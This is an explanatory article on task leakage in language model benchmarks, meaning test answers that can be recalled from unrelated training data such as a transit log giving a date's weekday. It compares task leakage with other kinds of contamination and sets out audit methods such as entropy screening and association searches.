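# Task leakage in language model evaluations: when a test can be answered from facts memorised in unrelated training data

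## What task leakage is and how it differs from other contamination

Task leakage is a fault in language model testing in which the test questions are absent from a model's training data, but the facts that settle the answers appear there in unrelated documents and tables. The model can then answer new questions from memory. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) uses the term in this sense. Its example is a set of workout records from the exercise-bike maker Peloton, in which a model had to give the weekday of each workout from a row that included its date.

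### Benchmarks and held-out tests

A language model is a program that predicts words from the words around them. Its developers train it on a very large collection of text, the training corpus, most of which they gather automatically. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that these collections are often too large for the developers to be certain what is in them. To measure what the model can do, researchers run it on a benchmark, which consists of inputs, the desired output for each, and a way of scoring. In one old benchmark task, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the score is accuracy, the share of correct answers.

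*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reduces benchmarking to one trick, splitting the data in two. Model builders can use the training part however they like, and the held-out test set is used to rank the results. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases of interest, and the model does not depend on them in any way, then accuracy on the test estimates accuracy on new cases of the same kind. With 1,000 test cases, the sampling error is at most about three percentage points either way at the usual 95% level. Without that independence, the estimate is unreliable, since a program that stored the 1,000 answers would score 100% but could not answer a new case.

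Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy from always giving the most frequent answer, and the lift is the model's accuracy minus that baseline, in percentage points. On one dataset of stroke patients in Gorla and Puduppully's study, a model reached 94.9%, but the baseline was also 94.9%, so the lift was zero.

Contamination is the general term for the presence of test material, or its equivalent, in the training data. For most of machine learning's history, the person who built the test also controlled how data was split between training and testing. Nobody controls that split for language models, because the training corpus comes from the web, where benchmarks also circulate. Any separation between the two has to be checked afterwards. For tabular data, the usual precaution is row-level deduplication, which means removing training rows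 that match test rows.

Even when the training and test sets don't overlap, a good score on the test workouts may be no evidence that the model can work out a weekday. The score may still be an excellent guide to the model's accuracy on other workouts from the same years.

### A table row as text

Gorla and Puduppully studied Tabula-8B, a tabular language model, which is trained to predict one column of a table row from the others. Its developers made it in 2024 by further training another model, Llama 3-8B, on T4, a public corpus of about 4 million tables from web pages and code repositories. T4 contains roughly 100 billion tokens (words and fragments of words).

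Since such a model reads only text, each row has to become a passage of text. Every column turns into a short sentence, with the question and the permitted answers around it. An invented row in the Peloton style would read:

> Predict the value of Workout_Day: Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The Workout_Date is 11/30/2021. The Discipline is Cycling. The Length is 30. What is the value of Workout_Day?

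Tabula-8B's real format differs slightly. It separates the options with vertical bars, repeats them at the end, and uses a special marker to show where the answer should begin. In the evaluation, four rows with their answers filled in came before the row being tested.

The answer is Tuesday, and it depends only on the date. You can calculate it from the fact that 1 January 2021 was a Friday. The date in question, 30 November, came 333 days later, which is 47 weeks and 4 days, so it was a Tuesday. Or you can just remember that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday. An association is a pair of values, such as this date and weekday, that go together in the world and that a model can memorise.

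### Three conditions

Gorla and Puduppully describe task leakage as the case where the evaluation dataset is missing from training and the task is nevertheless trivially solvable from training data. Spelled out, this amounts to three conditions:

1. No record of the test is in the training data.
2. The correct answer follows from an association.
3. That association is present in training data unrelated to the test.

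The Peloton test appears to meet all of them. A search of T4 for the workouts' identifiers, timestamps and instructors found no exact match. The date determines the weekday, and "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday" occur together in 844 T4 records from other sources, including a log of transit delays in Toronto.

The second condition rules out task leakage in a test that asks whether a patient will have a stroke. Plenty of training text helps a model guess, but no single fact in it settles the answer for a given patient. The third condition is looser. A calendar on a web page shows which weekday each date falls on, but on the most natural reading it still counts as unrelated to the Peloton data, because neither was derived from the other.

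The conditions describe a relation between a test and a corpus, not what the model does, so they establish only an opportunity to answer from memory. Gorla and Puduppully accordingly write that the task "may" reduce to recall. A match in the corpus also does not establish a training exposure, meaning an occasion in training when the model was taught the association. Developers may train on only part of a corpus, or use a table to teach the model to predict a different column.

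### Overlap, exposed labels and duplicates in other words

Gorla and Puduppully found contamination in eight of the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B scored highest. Most of it was cruder than task leakage. In complete overlap, the training corpus contains the whole test set. In label exposure, a training record contains the correct answer (the "label") to a test example. Complete overlap normally includes label exposure, but a single copied record is enough to expose a label. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied another kind, the semantic duplicate, a training item with the same content as a test item in different words.

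| Kind | Example of what is in the training data | Does row-level deduplication catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | All 753 rows of a test on women's employment, answers included | Yes, provided it compares values and tolerates renamed columns |
| Label exposure | Bitcoin's prices for 27 May 2019, with the closing price that the test asks for | Often, but copies in another layout can escape |
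| Semantic duplicate | A differently worded exercise in flattening a nested list, which is also a test problem | Rarely |
| Task leakage | A transit delay logged on Tuesday, 30 November 2021 | No |

The training copy of the employment data is formatted differently from the test. It has a column named k618 where the test has kids618, and it records the answer as yes or no where the test has 1 or 0. A program that compared the rows as strings of text would miss the match. Gorla and Puduppully found the copy by searching for unusual column names and then comparing values field by field.

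Semantic duplicates are even harder to filter out. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general version of the same problem also qualifies. They took pairs of test problems and training items that they had already confirmed as duplicates, and applied the filters that several developers had described for their own models, along with standard baselines. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

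A filter that compares meanings is unlikely to catch task leakage. It can match two exercises in flattening a list because they are about the same thing, but a question about a bike workout and a record of a late tram may share a date and a weekday and very little else. Even thorough decontamination work has this limit. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for exact wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. It compares whole tasks and leaves out the reference answers. This is a sensible way to look for copies and paraphrases, but it would miss a shared fact.

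Some cases are hard to assign to one kind of contamination, including one of Gorla and Puduppully's own. In a test on Pokémon, the creatures of a video game, a model must predict a creature's type (fire, water and so on) from its name and battle statistics. They looked up 98 of the test's examples in T4 and found every one with its correct type. They classify this as label exposure in their discussion but as complete overlap in their summary table. It could also be a third kind, because a name and its type are an association that any fan's list might contain. If the matching T4 records include the battle statistics, they are copies of the test records and an auditor can delete them. If they contain only names and types, the case is closer to the Peloton one. Auditors should therefore report how many of the test record's fields a match reproduces.

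### Task contamination

Two other ideas have similar names. The older is task contamination, described in Li and Flanigan's *Task Contamination* (2023). In zero-shot and few-shot evaluation, a model is supposed to have seen no examples of a task, or only a handful. If its training data included worked examples of the task, the evaluation is not really zero-shot or few-shot, even if none of those examples came from the test. Li and Flanigan call this task contamination and distinguish it from test data contamination, in which the training data contains the test examples and labels.

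They examined 12 models, from the GPT-3 series to open models such as LLaMA, on 16 classification tasks and one task of writing database queries. Their main method was to compare each model's results on datasets released before its developers collected the training data with its results on datasets released after. The models beat the majority-class baseline more often on the earlier datasets. They also prompted the models to produce training examples of each task. In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the training data and the model produced no training examples. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these combinations.

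A gap between old and new datasets could have causes other than contamination. Li and Flanigan found no relation between release date and the accuracy of models trained specifically for each task, which is evidence against newer tasks being harder. General instruction training would not easily explain why, between two successive versions of GPT-3, performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on newer ones. Their evidence from inspecting training data directly is less convincing. Vicuna, an open model with 33 examples of one inference task in its fine-tuning data, beat its parent model on that task by 10.6 points, but it also gained 10.3 points on a question-answering task for which the search found no examples. Li and Flanigan concede that such searches miss a great deal and that they could not determine how much of the improvement contamination caused. The models they tested date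 from 2020 to March 2023, so the finding of near-total failure on unfamiliar tasks is limited to that generation.

This differs from task leakage in the content of the training data. Worked examples teach a model how to do a kind of exercise, and the skill may carry over to any new item. A transit log only records facts about particular dates, so it helps the model only with those dates. The two can occur together in a tabular language model, though. If the model was trained to predict the transit table's weekday column, each row was both a worked example of weekday prediction and a source of the fact.

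### Training on the test task

By 2024, developers routinely gave models the kind of practice that had worried Li and Flanigan. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) called this "training on the test task" and did not treat it as misconduct. The term covers any use of knowledge about the test tasks at training time, even if no test items are used. For example, developers may mix question-and-answer templates into the training text, or choose sources of text according to how well the resulting models do on benchmarks.

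It does distort comparisons. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 models and two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions of general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and fitted the equation

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation spent on training, *c*ₑ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *ε* is noise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. *θ* was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When every model received the same additional training on material of the same type as the test, *θ* fell to half a point on both and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

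Memorised test items might have explained the original gap, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two further benchmarks. Newer models had no advantage when the evaluation scored how probable each model found the possible answers, but they did when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Since only the format had changed, practice with the format is a likelier explanation than memorisation.

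Spiesberger and colleagues later cited the idea as related to what they call shallow generalisation, where training on duplicates of some benchmark items improves scores on the benchmark's other items but not on related benchmarks. Gorla and Puduppully ran a comparable control for tables. They trained Llama 3-8B on general instructions without T4 (the model they call Alpaca), and made a second version, Alpaca+Q, with a further 10,000 examples of predicting a number's quartile, meaning which quarter of its column's values, ranked by size, it falls in. The extra practice removed Tabula-8B's advantage on such tasks except on stock and other financial data, the kind of data in which they had documented label exposure. This result would be expected if practice evens out familiarity with a format but not differences in memorised content. The same should hold for task leakage, since a thousand practice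 questions about weekdays will not help a model name the weekday of 30 November 2021 unless they teach it to calculate weekdays.

### Leakage in the older sense

The word "leakage" predates language models. Kaufman and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), defined it as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction "that should not be legitimately available". Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found that it affected 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. They define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship will not hold in the cases the researchers want to make claims about, so performance looks better than it is. Usage has since changed. Stoltz and colleagues treat contamination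 as one form of leakage, while Gorla and Puduppully use the two words almost interchangeably.

Task leakage does not fit either definition well. The relation between a date and its weekday is not spurious, because it holds in every dataset. It is also not obvious that the information is illegitimate. Anyone filling in missing weekdays would be entitled to consult a calendar, and a model that has in effect memorised one is doing the task it was given.

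Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings, but the first two headings do not help much in classifying task leakage. The first covers failures to separate training from test data, including duplicates, but the Peloton records have no duplicates in T4 as far as anyone has found. The second covers inputs that the model should not have, such as a patient's blood-pressure medication in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The workout date gives the answer away in a similar way, but it does so for any model, whatever its training data, so that is a weakness of the question. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of the shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, classifies leakage by how information about the test arrives. Its routes are samples from a common source on both sides of the split, near-duplicates, and repeated queries to the same test set,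 and an unrelated transit log is none of these.

Task leakage most closely fits Kapoor and Narayanan's third heading, which covers tests that do not represent the cases a claim is about. One type under this heading is dependence between training and test samples. In their example, a study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but images of the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets. Shared dates can create the same kind of dependence. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for claims about a population that has the same dependence, which is important for the Peloton test. The claim that the model can label workouts from well-documented years needs no correction, but the same score involves leakage if it is used as evidence that the model can do calendar arithmetic or reason about tables.

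## Deciding what the score should show and which tasks one fact can answer

An audit should begin with the claim that someone wants the score to support, because the same memorised facts can ruin one claim and leave another intact. Tabula-8B gave the right weekday for 99.4% of the Peloton workouts. People could cite that score for at least three claims:

1. The model is good at filling in columns with meaningful names.
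2. The model can do calendar arithmetic.
3. Training on tables taught the model to reason over tables.

A score supports a claim if the score is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If *S* is the high score and *C* is the claim, the strength of the support is the ratio P(*S* | *C*) / P(*S* | not *C*). In calendar arithmetic, a model that could neither calculate weekdays nor remember them would score around the majority-class baseline, about 21% here. So if the model had not memorised the dates, P(*S* | not *C*) would be close to zero, and a score of 99.4% would be very strong evidence of calculation. But a model that had memorised the dates would score about 99% whether or not it could calculate, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the score would not show whether the model can calculate.

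The claim about filling in columns is still valid if the model recalls the answers, as long as the claim states which years it covers. A model that relies on memory may fail on dates that few documents mention or that come after its training data ends.

The claim about tables has two problems. First, it credits training on tables, but Llama 3-8B may have learned the dates from ordinary web text before it was trained on T4. Second, even a model that calculated every weekday would use only one cell of each row, whereas reasoning over a table normally means combining several columns.

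Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) showed in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* that a model can predict well from one informative column but poorly from many. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, small classification tables as text, without any tools. In one experiment they included the answer as an extra column among up to 60 others, and the model found and copied it almost perfectly at most table widths. In another they took 31 datasets and replaced the columns with varying numbers of random weighted sums of the originals. As the number of columns grew, eight conventional methods held steady or improved, but Claude got worse. From about 16 columns it did no better than the majority-class baseline on most datasets. Most of the evidence comes from this one model, so others may do better.

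### Should prior knowledge count?

Many people who build models for tables would reply that knowing the calendar is the main reason to use a language model. Conventional methods treat "Tuesday" or "Spielberg" as arbitrary codes and usually ignore the column names. TabLLM, an early alternative, turned each row into text and used a language model to predict the answer after a few labelled examples. CARTE represented each row as a small graph that joined the column names to their values. In *TabSTAR*, Arazi, Shapira and Reichart (2025) place CARTE in a shift towards models that use text and outside knowledge. They built their system around a language model so that it could "invoke world knowledge" from its earlier training. *ConTextTab* (2025) names Tabula-8B as a primary example of the same approach, in which a model learns what column names and categories mean from many real tables.

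*TILE* (Lefebvre, Holzmüller and colleagues, October 2026), which shares two authors with CARTE, restates the case, arguing that a name such as Spielberg calls for knowledge that only a language model can supply. "E.T." on its own could be a time zone, but next to "Spielberg" in a table of films it is the 1982 film. The paper's system passes each row through a language model, then gives the model's internal vectors for the text columns, along with the original numbers, to a separate model designed for tables.

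This system led the best rival by 14.3 points on a normalised score for predicting numbers with 1,024 training rows, and by 7.0 points with 50,000. Lefebvre and colleagues think the lead shrank because methods depend less on outside knowledge when they have more data. That is plausible, but only seven datasets were large enough for the comparison at 50,000 rows, so the smaller lead may be partly due to the change in datasets.

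Critics accept that language models have this knowledge, but they object when people credit the resulting scores to reasoning. Gorla and Puduppully recommend that evaluators search the training corpus for the facts behind a task, and exclude tasks that require neither table-specific reasoning nor reasoning across several columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki also screened their datasets for memorisation. They showed Claude every row except those of one class, then asked it to label the rows of the missing class. A method that learned only from the prompt should never produce a label it had not seen, yet Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two classic datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers. They took this as direct evidence of memorisation. It is strong evidence, although a model might also guess that unfamiliar-looking rows belong to a class missing from the prompt.

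Çelik and Purucker make the bluntest claim in *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, where they write that large models have memorised the answers to many public datasets and repeat them convincingly. They work for Prior Labs, which sells a competing kind of model, TabPFN, so the company benefits if customers distrust language models on tables. Çelik and Purucker concede that language models perform well with 64 or fewer labelled rows, where understanding the words matters more than statistics, but they question whether anyone faces such a task outside benchmarks.

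The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Arazi and colleagues warn that earlier exposure may have compromised the results of models like Tabula-8B on popular benchmarks. Lefebvre and colleagues report that TabLLM, which predicts by generating text, lost to a method that only counts short strings of characters, so they don't think world knowledge is enough by itself.

The decision to include recall tasks should depend on whether the model will have the relevant knowledge where people intend to use it. Knowledge of film directors will help with a studio's catalogue, but web text contains little about the customers of a local bank. Gorla and Puduppully's advice to exclude recall tasks is therefore right for a benchmark of reasoning but too strict for a benchmark of data cleaning, which should include questions about weekdays.

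### Screening one column at a time

If the claim is one that recall would defeat, the next step is to go through the input columns and ask of each whether it fixes the label in the world, and not only in this dataset. Conditional entropy makes the idea exact. For a column *X* and a label *Y*,

*H*(*Y* | *X*) = − Σₓ *p*(*x*) Σᵧ *p*(*y* | *x*) log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*)

This is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once you know the value in the column. It equals zero exactly when each value of the column goes with only one label. Here are six invented workouts:

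| Workout_Date | Instructor | Length | Workout_Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2021 | Ana | 30 | Tuesday |
| 30 Nov 2021 | Ana | 45 | Tuesday |
| 1 Dec 2021 | Ben | 45 | Wednesday |
| 7 Dec 2021 | Ana | 30 | Tuesday |
| 8 Dec 2021 | Ben | 30 | Wednesday |
| 8 Dec 2021 | Ben | 45 | Wednesday |

Three workouts fall on a Tuesday and three on a Wednesday, so without any column the uncertainty about the day is 1 bit. Knowing the length reduces it only to 0.92 bits, because two of the three 30-minute workouts are on Tuesday and two of the three 45-minute ones are on Wednesday. Knowing the instructor reduces it to zero, because Ana teaches only on Tuesdays and Ben only on Wednesdays. Knowing the date also reduces it to zero.

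The formula gives the same result for the instructor and the date, but only the date necessarily determines the day. Suppose Ben teaches a seventh workout on Thursday, 9 December. He now has three Wednesdays and one Thursday, and *H*(day | instructor) rises to 0.46 bits. No genuine workout could raise *H*(day | date) in this way. You can check for this difference by asking how you would react to a record that broke the rule. You would conclude that Ben took an extra class if he appeared on a Thursday, but that somebody made a mistake if a record put 30 November 2021 on a Wednesday.

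Task leakage can occur only when a rule holds outside the dataset. Ben's timetable is specific to these six rows, so transit logs and web calendars will not contain it. A model could still learn it from the example rows in the prompt, but that is a shortcut within the dataset and needs a different remedy.

If a column leaves substantial uncertainty about the label in the test data, it does not fix the label, provided that the data are clean. (A table that stored dates in one time zone and weekdays in another would show uncertainty even though a date determines its weekday.) A result of zero is much weaker evidence that the column does fix the label, because any column whose values never repeat, such as a workout's identification number, gives zero automatically. When the result is zero, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a rule or a public record explains the match.

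When a column's value nearly determines the label, it helps to calculate the accuracy of the best possible lookup, which gives the most common label for each value. This accuracy is Σₓ *p*(*x*) maxᵧ *p*(*y* | *x*). In the six rows, a lookup by length gets four right, or 67%, and lookups by instructor and by date each get all six. If 98% of the addresses in a test lie in the main region for their postcode, a model that had memorised the main region for each postcode could score 98% without using anything else. In a small sample, a column with many rare values makes this figure too high and the entropy too low.

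### Common patterns

The same few kinds of association come up repeatedly. For each one, it is worth asking how else a model could reach the answer, because any alternative affects what a high score can mean.

| Pattern | Example | Another route to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date to weekday | 30 November 2021 → Tuesday | Calculating it |
| Name to category | Sharpedo, a Pokémon → Water | Hints in the name or the battle statistics |
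| Postcode to region | 75001 → Île-de-France | Similar postcodes among the example rows |
| Title to subject | "Jazz Piano for Beginners" → Music | Reading the title |
| Ticker and date to price | Bitcoin, 27 May 2019 → about $8,806 | Other prices in the same row |

A title differs from the rest because a model can use it even if it never appeared in the training data. Anyone who can read would put a new course on jazz piano under music, so a high score shows an ability to understand text, which is real but not specific to tables. Gorla and Puduppully cite a dataset of courses from the teaching site Udemy, on which Tabula-8B scored 99.5%, as one reason to check whether a task requires tabular reasoning at all.

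Checking columns one at a time can miss leakage. For example, a ticker (the short code for a traded asset) and a date together identify a price, though neither does alone. Auditors should therefore also check pairs of columns that jointly identify one event or thing, and take into account information that is constant across the dataset. The Bitcoin test has no ticker column because every row is about Bitcoin, so a model that recognises the asset needs only the date. The prompt doesn't name Bitcoin, but an opening price of $8,674 on a given day narrows the candidates.

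That test also has a cruder weakness, because its inputs include the adjusted closing price. For recent records, this is usually about the same as the closing price that the model has to place in a quartile, so the column nearly determines the label and the model doesn't need to remember anything. Auditors should remove such a column before testing for leakage, because otherwise copying from the input will look like memorisation.

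### Inverse links in FB15k

Knowledge graph researchers ran into a related problem a decade ago. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). The benchmark FB15k takes its facts from Freebase, a large collaborative database. It has 14,951 entities and 1,345 types of relation, with 483,142 facts for training and 59,071 for testing. Each test removes the subject or object from a fact, and the model ranks all the entities as candidates for the missing entry.

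No test fact appears in the training set, but Toutanova and Chen found in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015) that for 80.9% of the test facts, the training set already directly linked the same two entities. Often the link was the same fact in reverse. For example, Freebase records both the awards a person was nominated for and the people nominated for an award.

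To see how much this mattered, they built a deliberately simple model that checked whether two entities already had some other link and learned how well each type of link predicted each other type. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer), multiplied by 100. The simple model scored 79.1, while DistMult, a more sophisticated model that learns a list of numbers for every entity and relation, scored 63.1.

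Toutanova and Chen then made a harder version, now known as FB15k-237. They kept the 401 most frequent relations and reduced these to 237 by dropping near-duplicates and inverses. They also removed test facts whose entities had a direct link in training. The simple model's score inevitably fell, to 6.3, and DistMult's fell to 25.3.

Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tried an even simpler program that used only inverse relations. It treated two relations as inverses if facts of one kind came with the reversed fact of the other kind often enough in the training data. For each test fact, it looked for the reversed fact and guessed at random if it found none.

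| Share of test facts with the correct answer ranked first | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-only program | 65.8% | 0.7% |
| DistMult | 54.6% | 15.5% |
| ConvE, the new model of Dettmers and colleagues | 55.8% | 23.7% |

The abstract describes the program's results as state of the art on both FB15k and WN18, a similar benchmark built from a dictionary database. After an error in the program was corrected, that was true only of WN18. Another model did better on FB15k, ranking 69.2% of the answers first. Dettmers and colleagues also describe the 81% figure as the share of facts with inverses, whereas Toutanova and Chen counted direct links of any type in either direction. Neither mistake affects the main point that a program with no model of the graph beat several that supposedly had one.

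The drop between the two versions does not measure how much leakage had raised the other models' scores, because FB15k-237 also has different relations and harder questions. The removed information is also legitimate for some purposes. Toutanova and Chen admit that direct links could exist in a realistic setting, and an editor filling gaps in Freebase would want to use them. The links are a problem only when the score is used as evidence that a model has learned something deeper about how facts are related.

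In FB15k, unlike in the Peloton case, the training and test facts come from one database, so a researcher can list all the links between them. But the same method works for any task that the column screen flags. An auditor can write a program that only looks up the label in a public list. If the program scores as well as the language model, the test cannot show that the model did anything more.

### Recalling economic figures by date

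Economists have studied the date-to-value pattern closely because some want to use language models to reconstruct past forecasts. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic and market figures, often giving it only the figure's name and the date. The model's training data ends in October 2023, so they could compare its answers for dates before and after that cutoff.

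| Figure requested from GPT-4o | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation, average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| The same, given the two previous closes | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Direction of the day's change, given the two previous closes | 80.8% correct | 54.4% correct |

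The monthly figures after the cutoff cover only 17 months, but the S&P 500 results cover about 300 trading days and the contrast is large. For days before the cutoff, the model could give the index's level to within about half a percent from the date alone.

The rows with the previous closes are especially relevant to tables, which usually supply helpful context. Share indices seldom move much in a day, so anyone who knows yesterday's close can guess today's to within a percent. The average error was therefore similar before and after the cutoff and showed little sign of memory, but the direction of the change does reveal it. An auditor has to choose a measure on which recall and a sensible guess give different results.

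Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that a model's outputs alone cannot reveal how it would have forecast without knowing the outcome. A correct answer may come from skill or recall, and a wrong one may come from lack of skill or from imitating the beliefs of the time. Telling the model to forget does not solve this. When they instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, it judged whether quarterly growth in US output exceeded 2.5% with 97.6% accuracy for quarters before that date and 98.0% for quarters after it. The proof concerns periods that the training data cover, so it does not rule out testing on later events.

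They call the problem functional lookahead bias. They write that it can occur "even when the specific input text was never seen in training", because the model has learned the outcome from the rest of its training data. This is very close to task leakage. They also found signs of it in models' internal vectors. Vectors for sentences that named a date and an economic indicator but left out the number still helped to predict inflation and unemployment. A system like TILE, which reads such vectors instead of asking for an answer, could therefore pass memorised facts on to the model that makes the prediction.

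Recall varies a good deal, however. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) put similar questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which recalled unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War but missed many of the short-term swings in economic growth and industrial production. Their estimates of recall are lower than those of Lopez-Lira and colleagues, and they suggest that the model or the wording of the prompt may explain the difference. A date can therefore be enough for one model to recall a well-publicised figure but not for another.

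Part of the trouble may be that public sources record several versions of the same figure. Statisticians revise growth estimates after first publishing them, and Crane and colleagues found that Claude's answers blended the first estimate with later ones, whichever version they requested. Something similar may also explain why GPT-4o's month-end share prices were off by 0.4% on average for Meta but 36% for Apple, mostly on the low side. Apple split its shares several times in the period and Meta never did, so the model may have recalled prices that websites had since adjusted for the splits. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest instead that memory is weaker for companies with long price histories. When a figure has several versions, the date determines the label only if the test also specifies the version.

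## Searching the training data for the fact instead of the test row

After finding a column that determines the answer, an auditor next checks whether the training data contain the fact that connects the two. Developers' usual checks cannot settle this because they search for copies of the test.

### Why the usual filters find nothing

Here is the invented workout from earlier next to a record of a delayed tram. The tram's date, weekday and line come from a T4 record that Gorla and Puduppully reproduce, but the length of the delay is invented.

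| Workout (test) | Tram delay (training) |
|---|---|
| Workout_Date: 11/30/2021 | Date: 2021-11-30 |
| Workout_Day: Tuesday (the answer) | Day: Tuesday |
| Discipline: Cycling | Line: 501 |
| Length: 30 | Min Delay: 8 |

A common filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, looks for any run of 13 words that a test item shares with a training document. Written as sentences, the workout begins "The Workout_Date is 11/30/2021. The Discipline is Cycling" and the tram record begins "The Date is 2021-11-30. The Day is Tuesday". Apart from the fixed wording of the question, they don't share even two words in a row. Even if both records had the same column names and date format, and the workout included the answer, the longest shared run would be "The Date is 2021-11-30. The Day is Tuesday. The", which is nine words.

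A row match, which compares values field by field, does no better. After the dates are converted, the two records agree only on the date and, if the match includes the answer, on the weekday. A filter that requires all four fields to agree would pass the workout as clean. Lowering the requirement to two fields would make the filter flag any two records that both contain, say, a "Yes" and a 30.

In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) used a third kind of check for Tabula-8B, comparing only column names. They flagged a test dataset if all its column names appeared in one training table, and a stricter version also required the same number of columns. The looser version flagged 50 of the 169 datasets in UniPredict, the collection that includes the Peloton data. They chose column names because they worried more about the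 model learning a dataset's general shape than its individual rows. But the check misses the tram table, which has no column called Workout_Date. It would also miss the T4 copy of the women's employment data, whose columns were renamed.

These filters often miss even training items that have the same content as the test. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many confirmed semantic duplicates each filter removed for two benchmarks, CodeForces (programming contest problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises).

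| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full procedure for Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The 6.5% given earlier is therefore the best result on the easier of the two benchmarks. On MBPP, all the methods together missed more than 99% of the pairs. Language models confirmed most of the pairs, so some may not be true duplicates. When the researchers checked the first model against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

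No one has measured the same rates for task leakage, but there is little reason to expect anything above zero.

### The association search

An audit for task leakage needs the kind of query that Gorla and Puduppully used to find "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday" together in T4, but they ran it for a single date and in a single format. A fuller version has six steps:

1. Write each test item as a key and an answer, and ignore the other columns. The workout becomes (30 November 2021, Tuesday). If two columns together fix the answer, as a ticker and a date fix a price, the key needs both.
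2. List the ways in which people write the key and the answer. The date could be 11/30/2021, 2021-11-30, 30.11.2021 or "Nov 30, 2021", and the day could be Tuesday, Tue or a number.
3. Count the records that contain both the key and the answer. In a table, count within a single row. In ordinary text, set a maximum distance between them.
4. Count the records that contain the key and each wrong answer, in the same way and with the same formats.
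5. Repeat the counts for a random sample of test items.
6. Read a sample of the matches.

The second step can make the count too low or too high. The Peloton test writes its dates as 11/30/2021, and Gorla and Puduppully searched for 2021-11-30, so their 844 matches probably undercount the records that contain this fact. Searching for extra formats also brings in false matches. In the United States 12/1/2021 is 1 December, a Wednesday, but in much of the world it is 12 January, a Tuesday. Numbered weekdays are worse, because some programs number Tuesday 1 and others 2 or 3. Leaving out an ambiguous format is safer, even though it lowers the count.

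The fifth step matters because the score covers the whole test, and finding the fact for one date is weak evidence about the rest. Even if Gorla and Puduppully had drawn that date at random, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of test items whose fact is in T4 would run from 2.5% to 100%. If an auditor drew 100 items at random and found the fact for every one, the interval would start at 96.4%. The auditor should draw test items rather than distinct dates, because a date with fifty workouts counts fifty times in the score.

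The sample also has to be chosen without regard to difficulty. Gorla and Puduppully looked up the 98 Pokémon that Alpaca, their control model without T4, had got wrong. This was a sensible way to study why Tabula-8B did better than Alpaca, and it reduced false matches from common names. But the 98 were only about 12% of the test and were not typical of it.

An auditor reading the matches needs to check that each record links the answer to the key. A row could contain both without linking them, for example if 30 November is the date of an order and Tuesday is the day the shop is closed. The auditor should also look for signs that the record was copied from the test's own source, which would make it a case of overlap or label exposure. The number of separate tables the matches come from is worth recording too, as the exposure calculation below shows.

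### Wrong answers as a control

A count of matches means little without something to compare it with. "Tuesday" is a common word, and some records will contain both it and a given date by accident. Pointwise mutual information measures how far a pair exceeds this accidental level. For a key *k* and an answer *a*,

PMI(*k*, *a*) = log₂ [ *p*(*k*, *a*) / (*p*(*k*) · *p*(*a*)) ] = log₂ [ *N* · *n*(*k*, *a*) / (*n*(*k*) · *n*(*a*)) ]

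Here *N* is the number of records in the corpus, *n*(*k*) is the number that contain the key, *n*(*a*) is the number that contain the answer, and *n*(*k*, *a*) is the number that contain both. The result is in bits. Zero means the key and answer occur together as often as chance predicts, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences.

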